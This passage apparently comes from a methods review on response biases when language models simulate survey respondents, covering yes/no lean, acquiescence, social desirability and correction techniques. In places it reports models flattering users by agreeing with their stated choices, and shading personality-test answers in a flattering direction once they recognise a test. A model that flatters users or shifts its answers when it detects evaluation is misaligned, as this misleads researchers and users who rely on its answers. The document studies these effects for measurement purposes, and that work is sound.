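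Even without a tag, the measured effect depends on the neutral question. When Parikh compared "I should go with Luna, right?" with "Should I go with Luna?", agreement fell by an average of 17 points. The fall was significant in 81 of the 106 models, and none showed a significant rise.

Leading wording can therefore explain why an answer changes between two versions of a question, but not why many models favour one answer to a neutral question. Parikh counted only agreement, so a "no" could mean either that the model rejected the name Luna or that it declined to choose a name for someone else's cat.

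### Yes and no in the training text

A model might favour "yes" or "no" because that word follows questions more often in its training text. If so, the lean in base models should be tied to the word itself, disappear when letters replace the words, and stay much the same from one set of questions to another.

The first part of the prediction holds up reasonably well. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 open models on balanced sets of yes/no questions. All 12 leaned moderately towards "no" when the prompt included two worked examples. Instruction tuning usually reduced the lean here too. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave one of the two answers 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the tuned version.

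Bhatt and Ivanova also tried an older correction that roughly measures the model's preference between the words "yes" and "no" themselves. It replaces the question with an empty one, such as "N/A", records the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and uses them to adjust the real answers. If the lean came entirely from the words and the surrounding prompt, this should remove it. In the base Llama model, it removed about 90% of the bias on arithmetic questions and on questions about everyday situations, 53% on questions about the properties of objects, and 30% on reading comprehension. So the base model favoured one word before it saw any question, but that preference accounted for less than half of the bias on reading comprehension.

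The third part of the prediction fails. Bhatt and Ivanova estimated a correction for each model on one question set or prompt format and applied it to another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both bias and accuracy. Only 22% of transfers between question sets and 10% of transfers between prompt formats succeeded. If the models had a fixed preference for a common word, the corrections should have transferred much better.

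Neither study counted the words in the training text, so the link to word frequency remains a guess. The relevant count would also be hard to make, because it would have to measure how often each word follows a similar question in a similar setting. For example, "no" may be common after medical warnings and rare after friendly suggestions. That might explain why the lean changes with the subject, but an explanation this flexible is difficult to test without the training text.

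Word frequency is also a poor explanation for the differences between recent models. In Huang's approve/oppose test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards "no" and Claude Sonnet 5 leaned weakly towards "yes". The balance of the two words in Anthropic's training text probably didn't change enough between releases to reverse the lean. The later stages of training are a more plausible explanation.

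### Answering no when the knowledge is missing

Another possible cause is that a model gives a default answer when it cannot answer a question. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4o and three small open models on seven sets of factual questions. They first sorted the questions by whether each model had learned the right answer, a wrong answer or nothing relevant. For yes/no questions, they had the model choose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know", and kept only the questions on which it made the same choice with the options in three different orders.

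They then asked each question in two formats, one answered with "yes" or "no" and one with a choice between two options that expressed the same answers. For each format they calculated

D = accuracy when "no" is right − accuracy when "yes" is right,

and defined the negative bias as

(D for yes/no − D for two options) / 2.

Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right when the answer is "no" and 50% when it is "yes", so D is 0.40. With two options, it gets 75% and 65% right, so D is 0.10. The negative bias is 0.15. Subtracting the second D removes any tendency to doubt the claim and leaves the extra tendency to answer "no" that comes from the yes/no format.

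When the model lacked the relevant knowledge, the bias was positive in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and question set. It was weaker when the model had a belief, even a false one. Supplying a passage with the missing facts reduced the bias, as the explanation predicts.

So did allowing the model to say that a question was unanswerable. Among questions for which Qwen2.5-7B lacked knowledge and the right answer was "yes", 94% of its "no" answers became "unanswerable", compared with 30% of its "yes" answers. For GPT-4o, the figures were 62% and 34%. Many of the original "no" answers had apparently meant "I don't know". With the extra option, the models also withdrew some correct answers.

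This is the best-supported cause of a lean towards "no", at least for factual questions. It could also help explain Braun's finding that yes/no wording moved English answers towards "no", although Braun did not check what the models knew about the legal texts. It does not explain why other models lean towards "yes".

Opinion questions have no facts to look up, but a persona can leave out what the model would need to answer them. The retired nurse's profile may include nothing about zoning or trade policy. If a model treats this gap as missing knowledge, it may answer "no" both when asked whether she supports a policy and when asked whether she opposes it. A researcher who asked only the first question would count her as an opponent. Song, Yu and Yoon did not use personas, so this prediction is untested.

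### Human causes and their counterparts in models

Models tend to agree much as polite people do, though they need not share the motive of avoiding friction. Researchers who study conversation have long observed that agreeing is the expected reply to an opinion and that disagreeing takes more work. Models learn from text in which people follow this convention, which could be why two base models agreed more with a user who had settled on a name, even before anyone had trained them to be pleasant. Preference training can then strengthen the habit, because people rate supportive replies more highly.

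Models also show something like deference when they can see what the user thinks. Nearly every model that Parikh tested agreed more when the user stated a choice. Inappropriate agreement also rose, by an average of 7 points across 14 models, when Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the user's message. That result may not carry over to survey prompts, where the profile describes the respondent rather than the person asking. People who defer also have to guess what the researcher believes, and it is unknown whether models do anything equivalent when they read a questionnaire on its own. Personas that describe agreeable people could separately increase agreement.

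Satisficing applies to language models mostly as an analogy, because a model that answers with a single word does not get tired and cannot cut its work short as a person can. The nearest equivalent is the response it defaults to when it cannot answer a question. But people who satisfice tend to agree, whereas the models that Song, Yu and Yoon tested tended to say "no".

If models satisficed, having them reason before answering should reduce the bias, much as encouraging people to think carefully improves their answers. In Huang's study, reasoning greatly reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's lean towards "no". But step-by-step reasoning increased the negative bias in most of Song, Yu and Yoon's comparisons. The comparison with human effort is perhaps fairer for newer models that vary how much they reason, because they can skip reasoning on a question that needs it.

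A lasting tendency to agree is easier to find in models than in people. Parikh asked 91 models the neutral questions twice, and the models' rankings by how often they agreed correlated at 0.96 between the two rounds, compared with about 0.75 for people's acquiescence after a month. The high correlation for models is unsurprising, since a model stays the same unless someone updates it. The correlation also holds only for one wording of the question.

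## Agreeable personas and socially desirable answers

Socially desirable answers can look like acquiescence in models as well as in people. A model that tends to present its respondents as calm, kind and hard-working will agree with most of the items on a questionnaire whose statements mostly describe good traits.

Two statements from a widely used personality inventory can separate these tendencies. Suppose the persona describes an anxious person:

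| What drives the answer | "Remain calm under pressure" | "Get stressed out easily" |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Agree | Agree |
| Social desirability | Agree | Disagree |
| Faithful role-play | Disagree | Agree |

If the persona described a calm person, faithful role-play would produce the same answers as a bias toward socially desirable ones, so a researcher needs personas with some unflattering traits to tell the two apart.

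A balanced scale does not correct for socially desirable answering. If the anxious persona has a neuroticism of 4 on a five-point scale, unbiased answers would average 4 on the forward-keyed statements and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones. A half-point lean towards agreement changes these averages to 4.5 and 2.5, and the formulas for trait and bias still recover a trait of 4, with a bias of 0.5. A one-point pull towards looking calm instead changes the unbiased averages to 3 and 3. The formulas then give a trait of 3 and a bias of zero, so the error goes undetected.

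### Personality questionnaires that models recognise

The first major demonstration of this pull came from Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 statements, with a new chat session for each batch. If a model judged each statement separately, the size of the batch would not matter. For GPT-4 it mattered a great deal:

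| Trait | One statement per prompt | Twenty per prompt | Change, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

People generally regard the first four traits as good and neuroticism as bad, so every change was in the flattering direction. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 88% of the population. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta shifted the same way, and larger and newer models tended to shift more. Paraphrasing the statements, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

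Salecha and colleagues think the models recognise a personality test and adjust their answers. Given five random statements from the questionnaire, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source more than 90% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, its answers became more flattering even when it saw one statement at a time, by about as much as when it saw five together. The effect therefore doesn't require a longer prompt. The result doesn't show that a model is trying to impress anyone, because completed personality tests in the training text may contain more flattering answers than other text does.

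To test whether acquiescence was responsible, Salecha and colleagues wrote one version of the questionnaire with only forward-keyed statements and another with only reverse-keyed ones. The average shift was 1.15 standard deviations (0.76 points) with the forward-keyed version and 0.54 (0.37 points) with the reverse-keyed one. If the models had only become more likely to agree, the reverse-keyed version would have made them look less open, conscientious, outgoing and agreeable. The bias was smaller with that version but did not reverse, so acquiescence cannot be the whole explanation.

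Acquiescence may not explain the missing half. A growing lean towards agreement would partly cancel out in the original questionnaire, which mixes the two kinds of statement, so the shift there should have been between 0.37 and 0.76 points, but it was 0.82. The reverse-keyed version also contained added negations, which people find hard to process, and these may have weakened the effect for models too.

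The size of the shift depends on an odd baseline. GPT-4's answers to single statements were mostly close to the midpoint, perhaps because it had no persona and little else to go on. The 1.20 standard deviations therefore measure the difference between two ways of asking and don't show how far the answers were from a true personality. Newer models still describe themselves favourably. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness, compared with 3.55 for people, and 2.11 on neuroticism, compared with 3.04. Its scores were more flattering than people's on every trait except extraversion. Some of this may be accurate, since developers train assistants to be patient and thorough. A flattering profile common to most models would also help explain why Meyer and colleagues found that models differed mainly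 in their readiness to agree.

Health questionnaires make a useful comparison because the desirable answer is usually to deny a symptom. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) had four models answer questions about anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle as "a random member of the public". The models saw each questionnaire either one question at a time or all at once. In 14 of the 16 comparisons, they gave significantly healthier answers when they saw the questions together. Scores fell for anxiety and depression but rose on the lifestyle questionnaire, where a high score is healthy, so a general tendency towards high or low ratings probably doesn't explain the result. In one of the two exceptions, GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it saw the questions together.

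But the healthier answers were also more realistic. On the anxiety and depression questionnaires, the models averaged 13.0 to 17.5 when they saw one question at a time and 5.6 to 11.2 when they saw all the questions at once. Published averages for the general population are about 3. Most people are not severely depressed, so a lower score is better role-play as well as a more desirable answer. O'Malley notes that the comparison is loose because the prompt gave no age or sex. Still, it shows why researchers can't establish a bias from a shift in the desirable direction without also knowing how the person described would have answered.

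### Matching statements on desirability

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, solved this problem by inventing the people. They drew 50 sets of Big Five levels, with the traits correlated roughly as they are in humans, and turned each set into a written persona. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then completed questionnaires as each persona, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to give a really good impression. For each trait, the effect of the second instruction was

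d = average change in score / standard deviation of the changes,

with the sign set so that a positive d always means a more desirable score. If the personas' scores rose by 0.6 on average and the changes had a standard deviation of 0.3, d would be 2. The unit is the spread of the changes and not the spread among people, so these values are not comparable with Salecha's 1.20.

To design a questionnaire on which it is hard to look good, Okada and colleagues first measured how desirable each statement was. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated every characteristic thirty times, from 1 to 9, for how desirable it is in an adult. The two models' average ratings correlated at 0.993. On a separate list of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with existing human ratings. These results are good support for using models to judge desirability in English, though other cultures may value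 different traits.

An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements. Each pair covered two different traits, and the program made the largest gap in desirability within any pair as small as possible. The average gap was 0.03 points and the largest 0.18. Three of the pairs, with their ratings, were:

| One statement | The other statement |
|---|---|
| Respect others (9.00) | Remain calm under pressure (9.00) |
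| Don't talk a lot (4.98) | Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists (4.90) |
| Don't see things through (1.52) | Am often down in the dumps (1.50) |

In this format, called graded forced choice, the model reports which statement describes the persona better and by how much, on a seven-point scale. The scoring formula gives each statement a utility, u, which depends on the persona's traits, and assumes that the answer depends on the difference between the two. If a wish to look good adds the same amount c to both utilities, it cancels:

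(u₁ + c) − (u₂ + c) = u₁ − u₂.

A tendency to agree with both statements would cancel in the same way.

With ordinary ratings of the same 60 statements, the instruction to make a good impression significantly changed all five traits in all nine models (45 of 45 effects). With the matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 effects were significant, although some models still shifted noticeably.

The ordinary ratings clearly shifted towards desirability. Neuroticism fell and the other traits rose on a questionnaire with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements, so acquiescence cannot explain the shift. But the models were following an instruction, as when a model is asked to play an anxious person who is trying to seem calm. The experiment therefore shows that matched pairs work even when models are told to appear desirable, which is only indirect evidence about a bias that appears without such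 an instruction.

However, the pairs gave a less accurate picture of the personas. Okada and colleagues correlated each persona's intended trait levels with the levels they estimated from its honest answers. Ordinary ratings often gave higher correlations than the pairs, though most of the pairs' correlations were still at least 0.50. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because a comparison shows only how much better one statement fits than the other. A considerate, calm persona and an inconsiderate, nervous one might both answer "about the same" to the first pair in the table. The pairs also produced only 30 answers per persona, compared with 60 ratings, so a longer set of pairs might recover some of the lost accuracy.

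### Four ways of rewording political questions

Opinion surveys have no intended answer for each persona, but researchers can compare the overall distribution of answers with that of human respondents. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* made this comparison for ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, using 5,441 simulated Americans and three models. Many answers clustered on the socially acceptable option. On racial diversity and on drug addiction, GPT-4.1-mini gave almost the same answer for every simulated person. Acquiescence is a poor explanation, because a question such as whether spending on health insurance should increase, decrease or stay the same contains no statement to agree with.

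The study tested four changes to the prompt. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between people's answers and GPT-4.1-mini's at two temperatures. The divergence is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap.

| Strategy | Change to the prompt | Distance, T = 0 | Distance, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | None | 0.103 | 0.090 |
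| Reformulation | Neutral wording, third person, policies rather than groups where possible | 0.079 | 0.068 |
| Reverse-coding | The question describes the opposite | 0.242 | 0.230 |
| Priming | The persona values logic and objectivity | 0.143 | 0.135 |
| Preamble | A request for sincerity and a promise not to judge | 0.148 | 0.127 |

Only reformulation helped on average. It replaced questions about the respondent's own opinion with wording such as "How would this respondent assess" a policy. The answers moved closer to people's on nine of the ten questions with Llama-3.1-8B and on six with GPT-4.1-mini. With Llama-3.1-70B, they improved significantly on only two. Eight questions also appeared in the 2024 survey. In both years, reformulation improved GPT-4.1-mini's answers on the same five, including racial diversity and climate change, and worsened them on the same three, including income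 inequality.

Reformulation combines several changes, so it is unclear which one matters. Using the third person may help for a reason unrelated to desirability, because the model is then predicting a person's answer rather than giving its own. Less flattering answers were not always more accurate. Reformulation made Llama-3.1-8B choose "makes no difference" less often on a question about gender roles, although this was a common answer among people. The study acknowledges that it cannot separate desirability bias from ignorance of what a group thinks. It also drew each demographic characteristic independently, so its sample could include unrealistically many very liberal Republicans, which may account for some of the mismatch.

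Only six of the questions could be reverse-coded, so the reverse-coded average is not strictly comparable with the others. Reversing also changed the meaning of some questions. The original gender question described a man who works and a woman who looks after the home, while the reversed one described a couple who share both jobs. A person could easily approve of both arrangements.

The climate question had a different problem, because reversing it turned an item-specific question into an agree/disagree one. The original asked how much climate change is affecting severe weather, while the reversed version asked how much the respondent agreed that the two are unrelated. Any tendency to agree would now favour the less socially acceptable answer. Both Llama models came closer to people's answers on this question. Social desirability bias may have weakened, or acquiescence may have partly cancelled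 it.

The priming and the preamble often made answers more uniform. The preamble said there were "no correct or desirable answers", much as human interviewers reassure people about sensitive questions. The study suggests that this reassurance may signal to a model that someone is evaluating it. That explanation would fit Salecha and colleagues' findings, but the priming did similar harm without mentioning judgement. A simpler possibility is that telling every simulated respondent to be logical or sincere makes their personas more alike.

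### Agreeable characters

Some personas might agree more because of their character. In psychology, agreeableness covers trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. It differs from a habit of agreeing with statements, though a person who dislikes conflict may go along with others more readily.

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested this in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* with 275 characters and 13 small open-weight models. The characters ranged from a private equity partner who strips the assets of struggling factories to a therapist for victims of domestic abuse. Each model first rated every character on a balanced 40-item agreeableness questionnaire. It then replied as that character to 4,950 opinions from a user, each followed by "Don't you agree?" or a similar phrase. Shah and colleagues scored agreement as 1, partial agreement or partial disagreement as 0.5, and disagreement as 0.

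In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed significantly more. The table gives the average scores for six models, including two in which they did not:

| Model | No persona | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
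| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The correlation between agreeableness and agreement was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, but the gap between the two halves was only 0.08, and no model had a noticeably larger gap. A small difference can produce a high correlation here because each character's score is an average over thousands of replies, which removes most of the random variation.

Having a persona at all usually mattered more than how agreeable the persona was. In all nine models with a positive correlation, even the more agreeable half of the personas agreed less than the model did without one. Using a model's agreement without a persona to estimate agreement among its personas would therefore have given too high a figure for these nine models and too low a figure for Gemma 3 1B.

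This is evidence of role-play, probably mixed with sycophancy, and not of acquiescence. The user always stated an opinion, and Shah and colleagues never put the opposite opinion to the same character. In one prompt, the user called for schools to abolish grades because grades cause stress. A sympathetic character might agree out of politeness, or because she worries about stressed children. In another, the user claimed that people who discuss their mental health at work want attention, which the therapist has good reason to reject. The characters differ in occupation and outlook as well as agreeableness, so their scores partly reflect what they believe.

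If agreeable characters also endorsed the reversed opinions, their manner would be the better explanation. Only the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, seemed to agree regardless of content, scoring 1.00 with and without personas. Even for this model, the design cannot separate a habit of agreeing from deference to the user.

### Simulated respondents who like too much music

A question about taste involves no user's opinion and usually little embarrassment. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answer as 9,249 participants in a 2012 American survey of the arts. Each persona gave the participant's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models answered yes or no to whether they liked listening to each of 17 kinds of music. Repeated runs produced a total of 554,940 simulated respondents.

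The real participants liked 24% of the genres on average. Those simulated by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 liked 46%, and those simulated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet liked 40%. Since "yes" always meant liking a genre, this could be acquiescence, and Ma and colleagues suggest that training models to be agreeable may have led to more "yes" answers. They also suggest that the models learned what people write about music rather than what they listen to, and they note that their study design cannot distinguish between such explanations.

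The figures for individual genres do rule out the simplest kind of acquiescence. If GPT-4.1 had the right answer for each person but turned a fixed share of the noes into yeses, that share would have to be about 29% to raise the average from 24% to 46%. The last column, a new calculation from the published figures, shows what that would do to five of the genres:

| Genre | People who like it | GPT-4.1 respondents who like it | Expected from a uniform lean towards yes |
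|---|---|---|---|
| Folk | 19% | 82% | 42% |
| Classic rock | 51% | 96% | 65% |
| Classical | 28% | 56% | 49% |
| Reggae | 16% | 7% | 40% |
| Opera | 10% | 5% | 36% |

A uniform lean toward positive answers would have made GPT-4.1 greatly overestimate the popularity of opera and reggae, but it underestimated both. Social desirability doesn't explain the results well either. Answers meant to seem cultured should have favored opera as well as classical music, and answers meant to seem open-minded should have favored Latin music, whose popularity all three models underestimated.

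Exaggerated role-play explains more of the pattern. Being white raised real participants' chance of liking bluegrass by about 12 percentage points and folk by about 10, after allowing for other characteristics. For simulated participants, the figures were about 50 and 48 points. The models seem to have answered largely from stereotypes about who listens to which music.

The simulated respondents could still lean towards yes. Huang's results suggest that such a lean would matter most where the persona leaves the model undecided, and it would hardly show for opera if the model is confident that few people like it. The survey asked only which genres people like. Asking the same simulated respondents which genres they dislike would help to show whether they lean towards yes, because the lean would make them report disliking too many genres as well.

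## Reducing response bias in a simulated survey

### Deciding what to estimate

Whether a researcher should remove response bias depends on what the simulated survey is for. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) makes the general point that a synthetic survey should preserve the features of human answers that the planned analysis depends on. A researcher who wants to know the agents' stance on a duty to vote should remove any lean towards yes or no, but one who wants to predict the result of a human agree/disagree poll needs agents that acquiesce about as much as people do.

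Suppose half of a population believes in a duty to vote, and acquiescence adds five points to agreement with any statement, about the average in the older human studies. An agree/disagree poll will report 55% agreement. Agents with the same opinions as the population but no response bias will report 50%, which matches the true level of belief but is five points below the poll result.

The main argument for removing the bias is that acquiescence is an error in human surveys too. The amount varies between groups of respondents, so agents that matched one survey panel could be too acquiescent for another. Agents with human levels of acquiescence would overstate belief in conspiracy theories, as human surveys do.

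Pretesting is a good reason to keep the bias. If people would agree with a badly worded statement out of habit, the agents should too, or the researcher will miss the fault. The bias is also worth keeping when filling gaps in an existing agree/disagree survey, since the simulated answers have to be comparable with the real ones.

Removing the bias can also make a model respond less like people do. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that their 37 models acquiesced only slightly more than Lithuanian employees, so removing all acquiescence would probably have left most of the models acquiescing less than the employees did. But a human level of acquiescence does not guarantee human answers, since the same models' average answer was about half a scale point below the employees'.

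Estimating the stance and the lean separately seems best in most cases. The researcher can then leave the lean out or, to predict a poll, replace it with a human lean.

### A balanced poll

Suppose that 62% of agents agree that citizens have a duty to vote and, in separate prompts, 55% agree that citizens have no such duty. The other 45% reject the second statement, which counts as support for the duty. The two wordings therefore put support at 62% and 45%, and

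balanced support = (62 + 45) / 2 = 53.5%

lean towards agreement = (62 − 45) / 2 = 8.5 points.

The lean is half the gap between the two wordings' estimates of support, because it raises one estimate and lowers the other by the same amount. To predict a human poll that uses the first statement, the researcher would add a human lean to the balanced figure. With a human lean of five points, the prediction is 58.5%. The human lean has to come from a split-ballot experiment on similar questions.

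The calculation assumes that the lean is equal in both wordings, but the answers show only that the two leans add up to 17 points. If all 17 came from the first statement, true support would be 45%, and if all 17 came from the second, it would be 62%. So without assuming equal leans, we cannot tell from the poll whether a majority of agents believes in the duty.

The balanced estimate of 53.5% also assumes that the two statements are true opposites and that everyone holds one view or the other. If 10% of the personas have no view and would reject both statements when answering without bias, support and opposition add up to only 90%. Support is then 48.5%, opposition is 41.5% and the lean is 13.5 points. The balanced estimate is five points too high in this case, but the margin between support and opposition is seven points under either assumption. The margin is therefore safer to report than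 the level of support when some personas may have no opinion.

### Flipped pairs and rotated options

To run a balanced poll, the researcher asks every agent both wordings of the question and repeats each with the options in reverse order. Human respondents might notice the repetition, but an agent cannot if the software clears its context after each answer. At the price Lam and colleagues paid in their Singapore study, 1,000 agents could answer all four versions for about $1.50.

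Balanced answers seem to recover a model's stance fairly well. In 21 of the configurations Huang tested, the typical correlation across dilemmas was 0.87 between the balanced yes/no stance and the decision the model stated in its own words. The two methods use different answer formats, so a preference for a particular word or position is unlikely to explain the match.

A researcher can also reduce the effect of option order before averaging by using software that restricts the model to a valid option. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the options, added and removed letter labels, and measured how well each agent's answers agreed across the four versions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, the score was 0.27 when the researchers read the probabilities of the first token and 0.74 when they restricted the output. For models with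 1 to 3 billion parameters, restricting the output gave only 0.18, so it is not enough for very small models.

Some biases remain after this balancing. Flipped yes/no pairs can miss verdict attachment, the preference for affirming that Huang found with letter labels. Balancing also cannot recover an opinion that never affected the answers, so when the response bias is large, the estimate may contain little information.

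Simulated answers do not err in one direction, so asking one wording and subtracting a standard allowance for acquiescence, though simpler, would not reliably correct them. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) compared the answers of 2,000 American adults with those of GPT-5.2 personas built from the same people's characteristics. Across 305 answer options from 52 questions, the simulated share choosing each option was wrong by an average of 14.5 percentage points. Some shares were too high and others too low, with no clear overall direction.

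Morris and Leff also found that the model overestimated options that few people chose and underestimated popular ones. The simulated shares of two options differed by about 8 points for every 10 points of difference among people. Subtracting a fixed amount from each share would not correct this. Their firm, Verasight, sells human surveys and so benefits from such results, but the narrower spread of shares is consistent with the cautious answers that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė observed.

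### Item-specific questions

An item-specific question, such as "How important is it to vote?", gives the agent no statement to agree with. Rewording a statement as a neutral yes/no question removes less of the bias, because the agent can still favour "yes" or "no".

The best evidence from models is indirect. Huang's acceptability ratings, which resemble item-specific questions, varied much less between equivalent versions than the most biased models' yes/no answers did. But those models had no personas, and the questions were about moral dilemmas.

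Item-specific questions can still produce unrealistic answers. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) showed simulated consumers an idea for a personal care product and asked how likely they were to buy it, from 1 to 5. The question contained no statement to agree with, which removed the opportunity to acquiesce, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash still mostly answered 3, the midpoint, and almost never 1 or 5. Most people answered 4 or 5.

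Option order can still affect the answers, so the researcher should reverse the scale for half of the prompts. Forced choice and neutral rewording also avoid a one-sided assertion, but they have the drawbacks described in earlier sections.

A "select all that apply" list is a poor substitute for yes-or-no questions. In Morris and Leff's study, GPT-5.2 often ticked only one or two options. It never chose 24 of the 77 options, including four that more than 30% of people had chosen. In the music study, simulated respondents who answered yes or no to each genre said yes far too often. The studies used different models and subjects, but their results suggest that changing the format can replace too many yes answers with too few selections.

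Changing the format also prevents comparison with earlier polls. A researcher who wants to extend a series of agree/disagree results has to keep the old wording, but can add an opposite version of each statement to measure acquiescence.

### Correcting the answer probabilities

Researchers who can see a model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" can adjust them directly. Bhatt and Ivanova tested two corrections in their 2025 study of factual questions. Both work on the logarithms of the probabilities, so subtracting a number amounts to dividing the probability.

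The generic correction measures whether the model is more likely to output "yes" or "no" when it has no question to answer. The researcher gives the model only the marker that begins a text, records the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", and subtracts them from the log-probabilities of the same words after each real question.

The dataset-specific correction uses the model's answers to other questions from the same set. Its correction term is

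c = ½ × (mean of log P(yes) − mean of log P(no)).

For each new question, the researcher subtracts c from log P(yes) and adds it to log P(no). (Bhatt and Ivanova's text reverses the signs, which would double the average gap instead of closing it.) Bhatt and Ivanova estimated c on 80% of the questions and applied it to the remaining 20%, then repeated this with a different 20% each time until every question had a corrected answer.

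Suppose the two means are −0.5 and −1.5, so c is 0.5. If log P(yes) is −0.8 and log P(no) is −1.2 for a new question, the model would answer yes. The correction changes the values to −1.3 and −0.7, so the answer becomes no. The share of probability on "yes" falls from 60% to 35%.

The table shows how much of the average bias remained after each correction. A negative figure means the bias reversed. The last two columns give the relative change in accuracy.

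| Questions and prompt | Bias left, generic | Bias left, specific | Accuracy, generic | Accuracy, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, question only | −51% | −2% | −13% | +1% |
| General knowledge, with examples | 44% | 7% | +2% | +7% |
| With context, question only | −36% | 9% | −6% | +2% |
| With context, with examples | −108% | −6% | −1% | +5% |

The generic correction overcorrected in three of the four cases, and in one of them the average bias reversed direction and became slightly larger. The specific correction removed at least 91% of the bias and made the answers somewhat more accurate, so it is clearly the better choice for factual questions.

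The specific correction depends on an answer key with equal numbers of yes and no answers, which opinion questions don't have. If a questionnaire lists ten popular policies and the agents would support 80% of them without any bias, the correction will treat their support as bias towards yes. It will push the answers towards an even split, and the researcher will conclude that opinion is divided.

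Flipped pairs can avoid this problem. If the set contains every statement and its opposite, an unbiased agent's preferences for "yes" and "no" should cancel over each pair, whatever its policy views, so the researcher can estimate c from the whole set. This method needs the same assumptions as the balanced poll, and nobody seems to have tested it on simulated respondents.

A single correction could work in principle because, in Huang's fitted curve, the form of the question shifts the log-odds of every answer by the same amount, m/s, and c removes this kind of error. But the curve predicted individual dilemmas poorly, and the corrections in Bhatt and Ivanova's later paper, *RBCorr*, rarely transferred, so a researcher should estimate c again for each questionnaire.

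Many developers of hosted models also limit access to the probabilities. Ahnert and colleagues note that OpenAI's service returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which may not include every answer. They advise against using token probabilities for simulated surveys at all.

### Free-text answers

Another approach is to let the agent answer in its own words and have a second model classify the reply. Huang showed models a dilemma with two possible courses of action and asked what they would do, without offering yes/no or lettered answers. The second model classified each reply as favoring one of the two actions or making no clear commitment, and recorded refusals separately.

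Two judges from different model families read 23,035 replies. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of them, and their classifications agreed 99.3% of the time. In all 159 disagreements, one judge found that the reply had committed to a course and the other found that it had not. Swapping the order of the judge's options, changing its labels and repeating the classification did not reverse any decision.

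This is strong evidence that a second model can identify a clear choice between two options, but survey answers may be harder to classify. Two judges could easily disagree about whether "I suppose people ought to vote" means "agree" or "neither agree nor disagree". Even when judges agree, they could both be making the same mistake, so the researcher should check a sample by hand.

Ahnert and colleagues tried a similar method on political questions with personas, using the same model to write each answer and classify it. When the order and labels of the options changed, the larger models' answers were about as stable with this method as when software restricted them to a valid option (0.76 versus 0.74). The answers did not match individual people's answers better overall, and producing them took far more computing. For a question with clear options, restricting the output is probably the better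 starting point.

In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly for open-ended answers. Fixed options force an opinion into the researcher's categories, and an agent cannot mention a view that the list leaves out. Free text can include unexpected views and reasons, and can show that the agent misread the question. Of 53 simulation studies Ma and colleagues reviewed, only 11 included any open text and only 4 relied mainly on it.

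Researchers should treat the reasons in a reply with some caution. If a simulated conservative explains an answer by mentioning taxes, the reply is coherent and fits the persona, but real conservatives might not give the same reason, and it might not be what determined the model's answer.

Free-text answers are also harder to count and to compare with existing surveys than fixed-option answers, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. To compare them with a past poll, someone has to sort them into the poll's categories, and different rules for borderline replies will give different results. The people in the past poll also chose from a list, which may have prompted answers they would not have thought of themselves.

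A question that asks for agreement can produce acquiescence even when the agent answers in its own words. An agent asked "Do you agree that citizens have a duty to vote?" can write a full paragraph endorsing the statement by default. To avoid this, the researcher has to make the question open-ended too, for example by asking what, if anything, citizens owe their country.

### Matching free text to a scale

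Maier and colleagues had each simulated consumer write a short reply about buying the product instead of choosing a number. To turn the reply into a rating, they compared it with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, such as "It's very unlikely that I'd buy it" at the low end.

The comparison uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software calculates the similarity between the reply and each reference statement, subtracts the lowest of the five values from all of them, and rescales the results to sum to one. For an imaginary reply:

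| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
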